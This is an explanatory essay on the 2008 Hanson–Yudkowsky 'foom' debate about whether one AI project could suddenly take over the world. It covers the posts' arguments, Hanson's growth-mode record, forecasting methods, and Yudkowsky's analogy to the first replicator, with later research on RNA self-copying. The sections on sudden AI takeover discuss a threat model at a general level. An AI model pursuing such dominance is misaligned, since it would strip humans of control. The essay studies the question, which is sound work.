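# Hanson's "Setting the Stage" and Yudkowsky's "The First World Takeover" (November 2008)

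## What were Hanson and Yudkowsky arguing about in November 2008?

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was a series of blog posts, most of them from late 2008, in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about what would happen once machines became intelligent. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could go from negligible to dominant before anyone else had time to respond. Hanson, of George Mason University, thought this very unlikely. Yudkowsky, who worked at the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it a serious danger. On 18 November 2008, Hanson published "Setting the Stage", a short list of what the two agreed and disagreed on. Yudkowsky's "The First World Takeover" followed a day later and treats the origin of life as the earliest case of something tiny taking control of the future.

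Both men wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about forming accurate beliefs despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. It began in November 2006 as part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice of the launch, lists both among the founders, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A few dozen people contributed, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to the blog's "About" page. Yudkowsky recalls blogging there daily from August 2007 to May 2009. The debate was similarly fast, with short posts, replies within a day, and each man sometimes answering a position that the other had not finished setting out.

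Most readers now read the posts in an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Of the comments, it includes only Hanson's and Yudkowsky's, with links to the rest, and its text differs slightly from the blog's. For example, Yudkowsky's post of 23 June 2008 is titled "Optimization and the Singularity" in the LessWrong Wiki's list of the debate, but "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" in the ebook. The ebook also misdates Hanson's "AI Go Foom" to 10 November. That post quotes "Setting the Stage", so it cannot have appeared before 18 November.

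### What an intelligence explosion would be

Yudkowsky felt that Hanson's post gave him too much credit, and he replied in a comment that the idea of an "intelligence explosion" came from I. J. Good. Good was a British statistician whose 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines is the starting point of Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a still better one, and so on. An intelligence explosion, or "foom" in the slang of the debate, is the rapid rise in an AI's ability that such self-improvement would produce.

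The debate was about a local intelligence explosion, one that happens inside a single system or project. Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast, with the world economy perhaps one day doubling every week to month, but he expected the gains to spread across many people and firms. The two men debated this difference live in 2011. The motion, as Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry controlled of theirs.

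Both men saw two main routes to machine intelligence, hand-coded AI and whole-brain emulation. Hand-coded AI was the 2008 term for a machine that programmers design, using a few big insights and many small ones. Whole-brain emulation means scanning a particular human brain in enough detail that a computer model of it behaves as that person would. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* points out that an emulation could work without anyone understanding how general intelligence works, because its makers only have to copy the mechanism. The sudden takeover they argued about was one by hand-coded AI. The term fits less well now, because programmers in the 2020s write a training procedure and let the system learn the rest from data. Such systems still count as hand-coded in the 2008 division, since nobody copied them from a brain.

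### An older quarrel about forecasting

By November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about how to forecast for at least three years. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo had distinguished two methods. A forecaster taking the inside view studies the plan and obstacles of the case at hand and imagines how things will go, while one taking the outside view ignores most of those details and looks up how similar cases turned out. On a mailing list in October 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that no outside view of AI's arrival existed, because no past events were similar enough. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that useful comparisons do not need such close similarity. He proposed using past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events as the comparison class. Yudkowsky answered in the same thread that nobody could look up a list of such predictions.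 Whoever compiled one, he said, would have to decide which predictions counted and would probably remember the ones that suited the thesis.

The argument resumed on the blog on 20 June 2008 with Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity*. His comparison class was a set of four past jumps in growth, from animal brains to industry, which he had also described that month in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He then took up the fear that an AI in somebody's basement might grow within weeks until it could take over the world. Early adopters had gained from each jump, he argued, but by less each time, and he offered three reasons:

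- Fewer generations now pass in the time that growth takes to double, so a head start of a given number of doublings gives the leaders less time to out-reproduce everyone else.
- People have become better at sharing information, so a new insight can spread without its owners displacing everybody who lacks it.
- Economies have come to depend on each other. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more on outsiders.

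Hanson conceded that the point about generations was fragile but thought the other two trends were fairly robust. He expected the next jump to produce only moderate inequality, and he told readers to expect excuses for why that jump would be an exception.

Yudkowsky's response a day later, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), is a mock-Platonic dialogue. Plato argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so the living must come from the dead, and our souls must exist in Hades. An invented character, Phaecrinon, objects that life and sleep are different things. Plato retorts that this is just what a software manager says when he insists that his project, unlike all the others, will finish on time. Phaecrinon's best answer is to ask why life should be more like sleep than like a candle, which burns out and does not relight. Two people who each find their own comparison obvious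 have no way to settle the matter, but if they argue about how the thing works inside, they at least make testable claims.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had each identified a real problem. People do claim that their own case is special, and they are usually wrong. But comparing a case with similar past events corrects this error only when everyone agrees on which events are similar, and the two had no such agreement about four very different events spread over 600 million years.

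### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson opened the November round on the 12th with a thought experiment called "Fund UberTool?". Toolmakers use tools, so tools can form loops in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When a loop is short and the help is strong, the whole set improves fast. Such bursts usually run out, and Hanson counted at most three in human history that had a large, lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

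Hanson then asked the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist reviewing a business plan. In the plan, UberTool Corp has found a promising set of tools that aid each other. It will spend millions improving them in private, perhaps selling a few minor patents along the way, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The payoff would be so large that even a tiny probability of success might justify the investment. Hanson asked what would convince the reader that the probability was even that high. Yudkowsky replied that the firm would need to be doing something on the scale of the events in Hanson's list, although he thought farming was too low a standard.

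On 13 November, Hanson turned to a real test case. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer, published a plan for using computers to "augment" human intellect, in which he would build tools that helped his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed the results, including the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never claimed that his team could take over the world, but Hanson thought it hard to imagine better conditions for an UberTool: the most powerful invention of the century, a leader who saw its uses decades early, and a skilled team that worked on the plan for years.

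In "Friendly Teams", on 15 November, Hanson recounted how Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped them much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if this made UberTool implausible, a small team of AI minds was any more plausible.

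A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Engelbart had pretty much succeeded, since nobody could now design a high-end chip without the previous generation of computers. That is true, and it helps Hanson's case, because the loop of computers helping to build better computers ran through an entire industry and no single team captured it.

The case is weaker as evidence about AI. Engelbart's tools barely changed the people who used them, whereas a self-improving AI would change the system that does the inventing. Yudkowsky made roughly this point on 16 November, in a comment on Hanson's post about what lets winners pull away from their rivals. He emphasized "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and thought it helped explain why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and did not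 see that AIs had more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

A commenter on a later rerun of the posts, *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, explained Engelbart's failure in more economic terms. A discovery costs the same to make whatever the size of the firm, but a large firm can use it more widely, so a small firm that puts everything into better tools and nothing into growth is making a poor investment. The commenter suggested that an AI might avoid this problem by growing as well (across the internet, say), or because a process with no humans in it might have many easy improvements left. Much therefore depends on whether one project could produce by itself the thousands of small insights that Engelbart needed a whole industry to supply. Engelbart's failure doesn't settle this, because his project still relied on human minds.

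### Three ways of predicting

Yudkowsky's "The Weak Inside View" (18 November) explains why his theory did not yield numbers. The post begins with a conversation at a conference in Oxford, where Hanson proposed checking the theory against recorded growth rates. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought that his theory ought to yield numbers.

Yudkowsky wrote that when every part of a problem behaves predictably, you can calculate a result that nobody has ever seen. He called this the strong inside view. For example, engineers could plot the course of the first moon rocket before it launched, and they can verify a chip before anyone manufactures it.

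For ordinary projects, by contrast, the outside view works better. People have done such projects many times, yet they still plan too optimistically and overlook the snags. In one experiment, students expected to finish an assignment ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They also said that they had finished similar work in the past one day before the deadline. A planner should therefore assume the usual delay without arguing about why this time will be better.

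Yudkowsky thought that both methods fail for events without precedent, because the parts are not understood well enough for calculation and the record contains nothing similar enough to count. He thought this left the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes at work and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions only where the support strongly favors one side. This method can support a forecast that things should speed up at some point, but not that the doubling time will halve.

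Yudkowsky's worked example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power per chip, which is produced by engineers thinking at human speed. He argued that it was reasonable to extend the trend from 2008 to 2015, because the engineers would be much the same, but not past the arrival of minds that run a million times faster, because the cause of the trend would have changed. He would not say how fast progress would then be, or whether it would still be exponential, only that it ought to be faster. A decent objection is that chipmakers already put far more computing into designing each new generation of chips, and the doubling time had not shrunk, since each generation also poses harder problems. That is a reason not to expect much from a modest speedup, but it would take a remarkable coincidence for the problems to get harder by just enough to cancel a factor of a million.

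A more serious weakness is that the method had no track record. Yudkowsky wondered how it had fared against simply extrapolating trends, and admitted that he could think of hardly any cases where the two had conflicted. Hanson gave his own series a chance of between a quarter and a half of breaking, but replied that it was about time to see the analysis itself. "Setting the Stage", published the same day, ends with the same demand.

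### Why Yudkowsky turned to the past

Yudkowsky wrote about earlier world takeovers before turning to AI. Three days earlier, in a comment on "Friendly Teams", he had asked Hanson what distinguished Engelbart from the "two previous occasions" on which a world takeover had succeeded, adding that he did not mean farming or industry. He did not name the two, but his other writing that week makes it clear that he meant the origin of life and the rise of the human brain. Hanson answered with a link to his June post. They were evidently working from different lists. Hanson's began with animal brains and included farming and industry, where the pioneers' advantage had been modest. Yudkowsky's had only two entries, and he thought the winner had taken nearly everything in both.

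So on 19 November he proposed looking for disagreements about the past before moving on to the future, since those "might be much easier to discuss" and perhaps even to resolve. This also suited his method, because qualitative claims about causes are hard to check against the future, but we can at least ask whether they explain past events. This is a weaker test than a forecast, because anyone who knows the outcome can find a causal story to fit it.

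Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on the facts almost at once. Hanson commented that he could not imagine Yudkowsky really expected him to dispute anything important in "The First World Takeover", and the two went on to argue about which features of past events make them a guide to future ones.

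## What did Hanson say the two agreed and disagreed on?

Hanson offered "Setting the Stage" as a summary of his own state of mind, so the views it attributes to Yudkowsky are Hanson's reading of him. On that reading, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on seven points:

1. Machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, and is well worth thinking about now.
2. Programmers might build it directly, from a few big insights and lots of little ones, or engineers might emulate real human brains.
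3. It will more likely than not appear within a century, even though progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest the next few decades.
4. Many people say silly things about the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to try to believe the opposite.
5. Mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies.
6. Long-term historical trends suggest what will happen, but not strongly.
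7. Some people should be thinking about how to create "friendly" machine intelligences.

Two days earlier, Hanson had used the word "friendly" as if the worry were simply that one competitor would dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that he used it for an AI's values and final behavior. In his sense, a mind far more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it did not kill people or tell them what to do. Hanson apologized and reworded his sentence.

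Points 5 and 6 matter most for what followed. Hanson's case rested on a long-term trend and Yudkowsky's on what he took to be a deep insight, so Hanson was granting that his own kind of evidence is weak and that the other kind can be strong, though not that Yudkowsky had such an insight. On point 7, Hanson later leaned toward waiting. He said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that people should usually wait until a problem has appeared in a substantial form before working on it, although there could be exceptions.

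### Emulation or hand-coding first?

Hanson called the dispute over which route would succeed first a modest one. He guessed that emulation would, while Yudkowsky expected hand-coding to. Hanson took at face value the progress of hand-coding so far and the opinion of most older AI researchers that success was many decades off. Trend projections put emulation about two to six decades away, between 2028 and 2068.

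An emulation needs a fast enough computer, a detailed enough brain scan, and a model of how each type of neuron part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. In his IEEE Spectrum article of June 2008, Hanson expected the computers and scans within a few decades and thought the models might well take longer. He pointed to a Swiss project that had mapped and modeled about 10,000 neurons of a rat's brain by the end of 2006, and to a Stockholm team that had simulated 8 million neurons in 2004. The models were the weak part of the forecast because understanding of neurons doesn't follow a measurable trend, as computer prices and scanner resolution do. Hanson's only argument was that modest effort had already produced adequate models of some parts, and he saw no reason for the rest to be harder.

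### Under 1% against over 10%

The largest disagreement was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Yudkowsky did not correct that figure when he commented on the post.

A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the two men's odds differed by a factor of at least 11. To move from the lower probability to the higher, a person would need evidence at least 11 times as likely if the sudden takeover is coming as if it is not. It takes only three or four heads in a row to get about that much evidence that a coin has two heads.

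Some of the gap may come from their smaller dispute over whether emulations or hand-coded AI will arrive first, since a sudden takeover by hand-coded AI is less likely if emulations do. Suppose, for illustration, that Hanson gave hand-coded AI a one-in-three chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it two in three. That would account for a factor of two, but they would still differ by a factor of five or more on how likely a hand-coded AI would be to take over suddenly once it existed.

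### Why Hanson left the proof to Yudkowsky

Hanson traced these differences to the ideas each man trusted. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but here he relied most on concepts from people who study economic growth. He argued that those concepts help explain innovation in biology as well as in economies, and that they show deep similarities between events that look quite different. He said Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own, which few other analysts had adopted and which had no record of success on a variety of problems. Hanson concluded that Yudkowsky needed to show how his analysis led him to expect hand-coded AI soon, and in the form of one suddenly superpowerful machine. In a comment, he added that earlier accounts of such a jump were "pretty hand-wavy" compared with the detail that growth economists usually work out, and he asked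 for the best available version so that he could criticize it.

This is a fair rule for deciding whom to believe by default, because a concept that many people have used on many problems has had plenty of chances to fail. But growth economics had been tested only on economies where humans, not machines, did all the inventing. A burden of proof also determines only who has to argue next, so Hanson still needed his own evidence that the right figure in the meantime is below 1%.

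### The growth record

Hanson had set out that evidence in June, in the IEEE Spectrum article and in the Overcoming Bias post that Yudkowsky quoted on 18 November. He saw history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which something doubles at a steady rate, separated by rare and abrupt jumps to a much faster rate. In the table, the dates come from the post and most of the rest comes from the article. The doubling time for brains is the length of the brain period divided by its 16 doublings, and the speed-up of 150 follows from that doubling time.

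| Growth mode | Began (years ago) | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million | about 37 million years | 16 | |
| Human hunting | 2 million | about 250,000 years | 9 | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 10,000 | about 900 years | 7 | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 200 | about 15 years | 10 so far | about 60-fold |

For the hunters, Hanson used population as a stand-in for the size of the economy. The population rose from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people in 2 million years. That is between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years. The farming and industry figures rest on economic historian Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output over the past 7,000 years.

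Hanson wrote that if the next jump resembled the last two, growth would speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold, and an economy that now doubles in 15 years or so would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". These figures are inconsistent, because speeding up a 15-year doubling time by that much gives about three weeks to three months. Hanson's range requires a current doubling time of about five years. He probably based the forecast on his 2000 paper on long-term growth, which separated out the slower farming growth still mixed into the world economy and estimated that the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years. Starting from 6.3 years, the new doubling time would be between nine days and a little over five weeks.

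Hanson's later forecasts fit the 15-year figure. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an op-ed from the time when GPT-3 was in the news, he wrote that the world economy could double "every few months or even faster", a speed-up he put at more than 60-fold. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a similar line from another of his posts. The slip changes little, because even an economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year.

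Hanson's claim that the next jump was perhaps overdue is weaker. It assumes that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, and industry has already had ten, compared with seven for farming. But seven doublings of 900 years take only about 6,300 years, which matches the span of DeLong's data. If farming began 10,000 years ago, as stated in the June post, it had about eleven doublings and industry is not overdue. Hanson also considered the brain era's 16 doublings, which he said would put the next jump at around 2075. The six more doublings industry would need to reach 16, at 15 years each, would take until nearly 2100.

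Hanson also thought change could be very fast. If the next jump in growth were as gradual as the industrial revolution, he wrote, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

### How much can so few cases show?

Only two of the jumps, to farming and to industry, have even rough economic figures for both before and after, and the figures for the hunters are two population estimates and an assumption of steady growth between them. An error in the estimates would not matter much. Starting with 100,000 protohumans instead of 10,000 would raise the doubling time only from about 230,000 years to about 380,000. The assumption of steady growth matters more, because two estimates cannot test it. Hanson called the earlier jumps very speculative, and the quantity that doubles changes from brain size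 to population to economic output.

Even if one unchanging process produced all the jumps, the range between two of them would be a poor guide to a third. The third would have only a one in three chance of falling between the first two, since each of the three is equally likely to be the middle value. Including the roughly 150-fold jump from brains to hunting raises the chance that the next jump falls within the range to one in two.

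Yudkowsky objected that the process might well change. He would not extend Hanson's series without knowing what had driven it, just as he would not extend Moore's law past the point where faster minds replaced human engineers. He asked why the jumps occurred, why they had been similar, and whether the same causes were still at work. He noted that house prices had gone up for a long time and then gone down, without even a great change in the underlying causes.

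Hanson gave part of an answer in the Spectrum article. He argued that improving one small sector of the economy brings diminishing returns, so speeding up everything at once would require relieving the shortage of human labor, which earns about two-thirds of income in rich countries. The later op-ed makes the point more simply. A typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, but its workers take decades to raise. If factories could also make the workers, the whole economy could double every few months. This is the kind of causal argument Yudkowsky wanted, and it supports the forecast better than the series does. It does not explain why farming and industry should have brought speed-ups of similar size.

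Hanson gave a chance of a quarter to a half that the series would break, so a break would not have surprised him much. This was a large concession, and it limits how far the record supports his view. For the overall chance of a sudden takeover to be below 1%, the chance of one given a break must be under 4% if the series has a one-in-four chance of breaking, and under 2% if it has a one-in-two chance. A break might just mean slower growth, with no takeover by anyone. Still, Hanson must have had some reason besides the growth rates for thinking a takeover so unlikely, because they measure how fast the total grows, not who gets it. The reason he had given in June was that pioneers had gained less from each successive jump.

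### How the forecasts had fared by late 2026

Hanson's forecast that emulation would beat hand-coding was never strictly tested, because the leading AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, which are neither emulated nor literally hand-coded. If hand-coding includes everything not copied from a brain, Yudkowsky's guess looks much better. Emulation isn't late by Hanson's dates, since his range starts in 2028. His mistake was to trust the view that the alternative to emulation was many decades away.

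Hanson's forecasts moved later as AI improved. In 2008 he had accepted AI researchers' opinion, but Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, reported that Hanson thought human-level AI was a century away, perhaps several, while researchers estimated about 50 years. The op-ed gives a median date of roughly 2150, which is also beyond the century in his third point of agreement, and Hanson was "pretty sure" that it would not happen within thirty years. He explained that impressive demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950. One batch had led him to leave graduate school for AI research in 1983, wrongly thinking that human-level machines must be near. He preferred to watch the share of world income that went to AI, which had long been tiny and was rising very slowly. He also rated emulation "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first.

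In *The Age of EM*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes future technologies, Hanson (2026) returned to the world of emulations from his book of the same name. The talk shows that he is still interested in the scenario, but not how likely he now thinks it is.

The median of 2150 looks very late from 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. Superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, did even worse. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Eighteen months of fast progress cannot refute a forecast for the next century. But Hanson argued that such bursts come every decade and leave human-level AI as far off as before, and this one has gone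 much further than the earlier ones.

The gap between informed people has narrowed as well. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) presents a November conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Even Erdil expects full automation by about 2040. Unlike the 2008 question, however, theirs does not require a single project to come out on top. An explosion whose gains spread across many firms would count, and Hanson had expected something close to that all along.

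## How does Yudkowsky argue that the first replicator took over the world?

"The First World Takeover" begins with the Big Bang, long before Hanson's growth record, which starts with animal brains 600 million years ago. Yudkowsky argued that the sharpest break since the Big Bang came with the first replicator, a pattern that makes copies of itself, because it was the first thing to search for improvements and build on the ones it found.

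Yudkowsky's argument relies on his idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection and human design are both examples. Natural selection produces birds that can fly, even though almost every way of arranging a bird's atoms gives something that can't. Yudkowsky measured the smallness of the target in bits. A result has n bits of optimization if chance alone would produce something as good only once in 2ⁿ tries.

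### Before life

Yudkowsky wrote that "nothing much happened" for the first nine billion years. The chance of seeing a given kind of thing was its chance of forming multiplied by how long it lasted, which is why there are so many stars and helium atoms.

Improbable things then turned up only if there were enough attempts. Forty bits is about one chance in a trillion, so finding one example would take roughly a trillion attempts. A thousand bits is one chance in about 10³⁰¹, and the universe has not had time for nearly that many attempts. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, quotes a very generous upper limit of 10¹⁴⁰ on the number of chance events since the Big Bang.

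Yudkowsky argues that the early universe lacked cumulative search, in which each step starts from the best results so far. For example, a star that burned unusually long did not make the next star burn longer.

One reader objected that lightning finds a short path to the ground, streams find short routes to the sea, and cracks follow the weakest line. By Yudkowsky's own definition these paths are small targets, so he was wrong to say that there was "no optimization whatsoever" before life. But one bolt of lightning does not help later bolts find better paths, so the objection doesn't refute his point about cumulative search.

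A later reader objected that much had happened before the first replicator, since atomic nuclei, chemistry, stars, supernovae and planets would each have astonished an observer who knew only what came before. This objection counts against Yudkowsky's claim that the replicator was the first event nobody could have predicted by extending past trends, but it doesn't show that any of the earlier surprises could improve on itself.

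Yudkowsky conceded that the universe was not always drawing from the same distribution, because stars made planets more likely, and planets made pools of amino acids and RNA bases more likely. Life might even have started as a catalytic hypercycle, a loop of chemicals in which each helps the next to form, in which case there was no single first molecule.

### What copying adds

Yudkowsky supposes that the first replicator had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming and then made ten billion copies of itself. Someone sampling at random across all planets with suitable pools would then be ten billion times as likely to find a replicator, with a chance of 10⁻²⁰. The pattern's improbability has fallen by about 33 bits, from about 100 to about 66. The copies all fill one pool, and nearly all pools still contain no replicators.

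Yudkowsky thought the copying errors mattered far more than this gain. Most errors were useless, but a few produced replicators that copied themselves better than the original. Those became common, and errors in copying them then produced new patterns close to theirs.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a population can find a 10-bit improvement by trying about a thousand variants. Cumulative search could then gain 1,000 bits through a hundred such improvements in a row, using about 100,000 trials, while blind sampling would need 10³⁰¹. This advantage depends on a path of small improvements, so cumulative search does no better than luck at finding a good design that has nothing useful near it.

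### Does the material matter?

All the copies of the first replicator together would have weighed less than any mountain on the early Earth. Yudkowsky thought their weight was irrelevant, and he gave two thought experiments to show this.

In the first, a small device calculates how well a pattern would copy itself, then examines the neighbors of good patterns in proportion to their scores. It would find the same designs as evolution with hardly any material, because evolution needs the material only to score designs by their number of copies. This is right about the purpose of the copies but understates the difficulty of the device's task. To score a molecule, the device would have to know how it behaves in a real pool, whereas in evolution the molecule actually forms there and succeeds or fails. A commenter added that the target of a search also matters. A brain that searched only for good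 chess strategies would have changed nothing if it had appeared by chance.

In the second thought experiment, Yudkowsky replaces the first few tons of primitive life with a few dozen modern cells, such as algae and bacteria. The mass of life collapses, yet history jumps ahead by billions of years. Yudkowsky expected the mass to recover in "a handful of easy doublings", but a bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so recovery would take more than fifty. At one doubling a day, that is still only about two months.

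Yudkowsky also mentioned adding *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons. A reader replied that the worm would starve, because the experiment had just removed its food. The example still works without the worm, since the alga could live on light. But the worm's starvation would show that a search produces designs for a particular environment, and *C. elegans* evolved in a world already full of other life.

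### What "took over" means

Yudkowsky argues that the first replicator took over the world in the sense that the future came to depend on that one pattern and hardly at all on the molecules around it. Removing it would have changed everything afterwards, while rearranging the molecules next to it would have changed very little. He did not mean that replicators make up most of the world, since life is still only a thin film on the planet. Every living thing descends from the first replicator, and nonliving things such as hills have no descendants, so there were no outsiders with whom to share or trade improvements.

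He then corrected himself: "Really it was evolution that took over the world", since the first replicator's descendants soon outcompeted it and few copies of the original pattern are still around.

One reader correctly pointed out that living things have so far shaped only the surface of one planet. Yudkowsky's claim about the fate of the stars is a forecast, but his claim of a takeover holds for the Earth's surface, since living things put the oxygen in the air.

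It is harder to say what would have happened without that first replicator. If another would have formed a million years later, the Earth would have filled with life anyway, and only the details depended on which molecule came first. The importance of one "small handful of atoms" therefore depends on how improbable the origin of life was.

### How improbable was it?

Yudkowsky assumed that the first replicator was very improbable. He doubted that earlier replicators had formed and failed, because if replicators were that easy to make, "the stars would teem with life already". Several readers pointed out that although the absence of visible alien civilizations suggests that some step between dead matter and such a civilization is hard, the hard step could be the one from life to intelligence. Civilizations might also be unable to leave their solar systems, or might prefer to hide.

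The best evidence about the first step is how early life appeared. Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago, and a recent study dates the last common ancestor of everything now alive to about 4.2 billion years ago. This is weaker evidence that life starts easily than it seems. If intelligence usually takes around four billion years to evolve and a planet stays habitable for little more than five, intelligent observers will exist only on planets where life began early.

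Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allowed for this effect. In his formula, the evidence favors a fast origin over a slow one by a factor of at least the lifespan of Earth's biosphere divided by twice the time life took to appear. With a lifespan of 5.3 billion years and a delay of 0.2 billion, that is 13 to 1. With the oldest fossils he used, from 3.7 billion years ago, it is less than 4 to 1, so the result depends heavily on the new date for the common ancestor. Kipping also warned that planets like the early Earth may be rare.

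Someone who started out undecided would now be about 93% sure that life starts quickly on such planets. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) also assumes equal starting odds and gets a probability above 91% by a different argument. But equal odds are a strong assumption. Someone who started out 99% sure that life hardly ever starts would still be 88% sure after a factor of 13. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, show that the early start does not rule out life being extremely rare. The few planets with observers could have had an early start by luck, and that luck is about as likely whether life is rare or vastly rarer.

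Hanson commented that life more likely than not began before the Earth did, which would shorten Yudkowsky's nine billion dull years. He thought this hardly mattered, but it matters a good deal for the evidence from timing, because if life arrived from elsewhere, its early appearance here is only weak evidence of how easily it starts. Kipping found that an origin on Mars would lower the odds only to about 9 or 10 to 1. He thought an origin around another star implausible, because an object from interstellar space hits the Earth only about once in 200 million years, so nearly all such objects would have had to carry life. That estimate uses the number of objects passing through the solar system today, but the Sun probably formed in a crowded cluster, where there may have been many more.

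### Can RNA copy itself?

In Yudkowsky's most dramatic version of the story, a single strand of RNA, "a few dozen bases long", forms by accident. There was little laboratory support for this in 2008. Koonin (2007), in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*, was pessimistic about the prospects for an RNA that copies RNA, because the best candidates could add only about ten bases to a strand. He suggested that a far more complex system might have arisen by chance somewhere in an infinite universe.

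The prospects are much better now. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, put about 12 trillion random RNA sequences through 18 rounds of selection for the ability to copy RNA. The result was QT45, which is just 45 bases long. QT45 can carry out both steps needed to copy an RNA strand, which are building the strand's complement (a strand whose bases pair with its own) and then using that complement as a template for the original.

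A particular sequence of 45 bases has 90 bits of improbability, or one chance in about 10²⁷, which is not far from Yudkowsky's invented 10⁻³⁰. But many different sequences fold into a shape that works. Gianni and colleagues estimate that about one random sequence in 10¹⁶ would work, which is 53 bits. Their starting pool still had only about a one in a thousand chance of containing such a sequence, and they infer that RNAs able to copy RNA are more common than anyone had thought. These odds apply only if there is a supply of long enough strands, and even 40 to 50 bases may be too long to form spontaneously, according to *Exonuclease Ribozyme Encoded in a Circular Genome*.

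QT45 is not yet a self-sustaining replicator. The two steps took place in separate reactions, each with a yield of about 0.2% after 72 days. Under QT45's usual reaction conditions, about a third of the molecules would fall apart in that time. It also makes too many copying errors. It copies each base correctly about 94% of the time. In a model by Gianni and colleagues, working versions would make up less than 0.5% of the population at that accuracy, compared with about 12% at 97.4%. The search Yudkowsky describes needs some copying errors, but with too many, the working sequences it has already found are lost.

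A single RNA strand could not have started the process. Higgs points out that an RNA that copies other RNAs cannot copy itself, because it must be folded to work and unfolded to serve as a template. It needs other copies and their complements nearby, so he thinks a slower kind of copying, without an RNA copier, probably came first. The copier also copies useless sequences. In a well-mixed pool these crowd it out completely, but it can survive on a surface or inside tiny membranes, where copies stay close together. In one of Higgs's simulations, it survived on a surface with up to about 14% of copies faulty. The first replicator was therefore probably a small, confined population, and some cumulative search may have begun before it.

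Endres (2025), in *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, uses a calculation to argue for cumulative search. He estimates that a simple cell contains a billion bits of information. Chemistry could gather that much in 500 million years at only two bits a year if it kept what it gained, but would need 10¹⁷ years if progress changed direction at random about once a year. The billion-bit estimate is very rough, based mainly on the size of a computer model of a modern bacterium, and the first replicator would have needed far less information.

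### A test with random programs

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer experiment similar to the origin of life. It started with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Most byte values did nothing, but ten were instructions, such as copying a byte from one place to another. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and split it again. Programs could therefore overwrite themselves and each other, but nothing rewarded them for copying.

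Self-copying programs still took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. A copier in the starting mixture was not usually the cause, since only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds. When the researchers planted a working copier at the start, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time. If chemistry was similar, several replicators may well have formed and died out before one spread, which Yudkowsky had thought unlikely.

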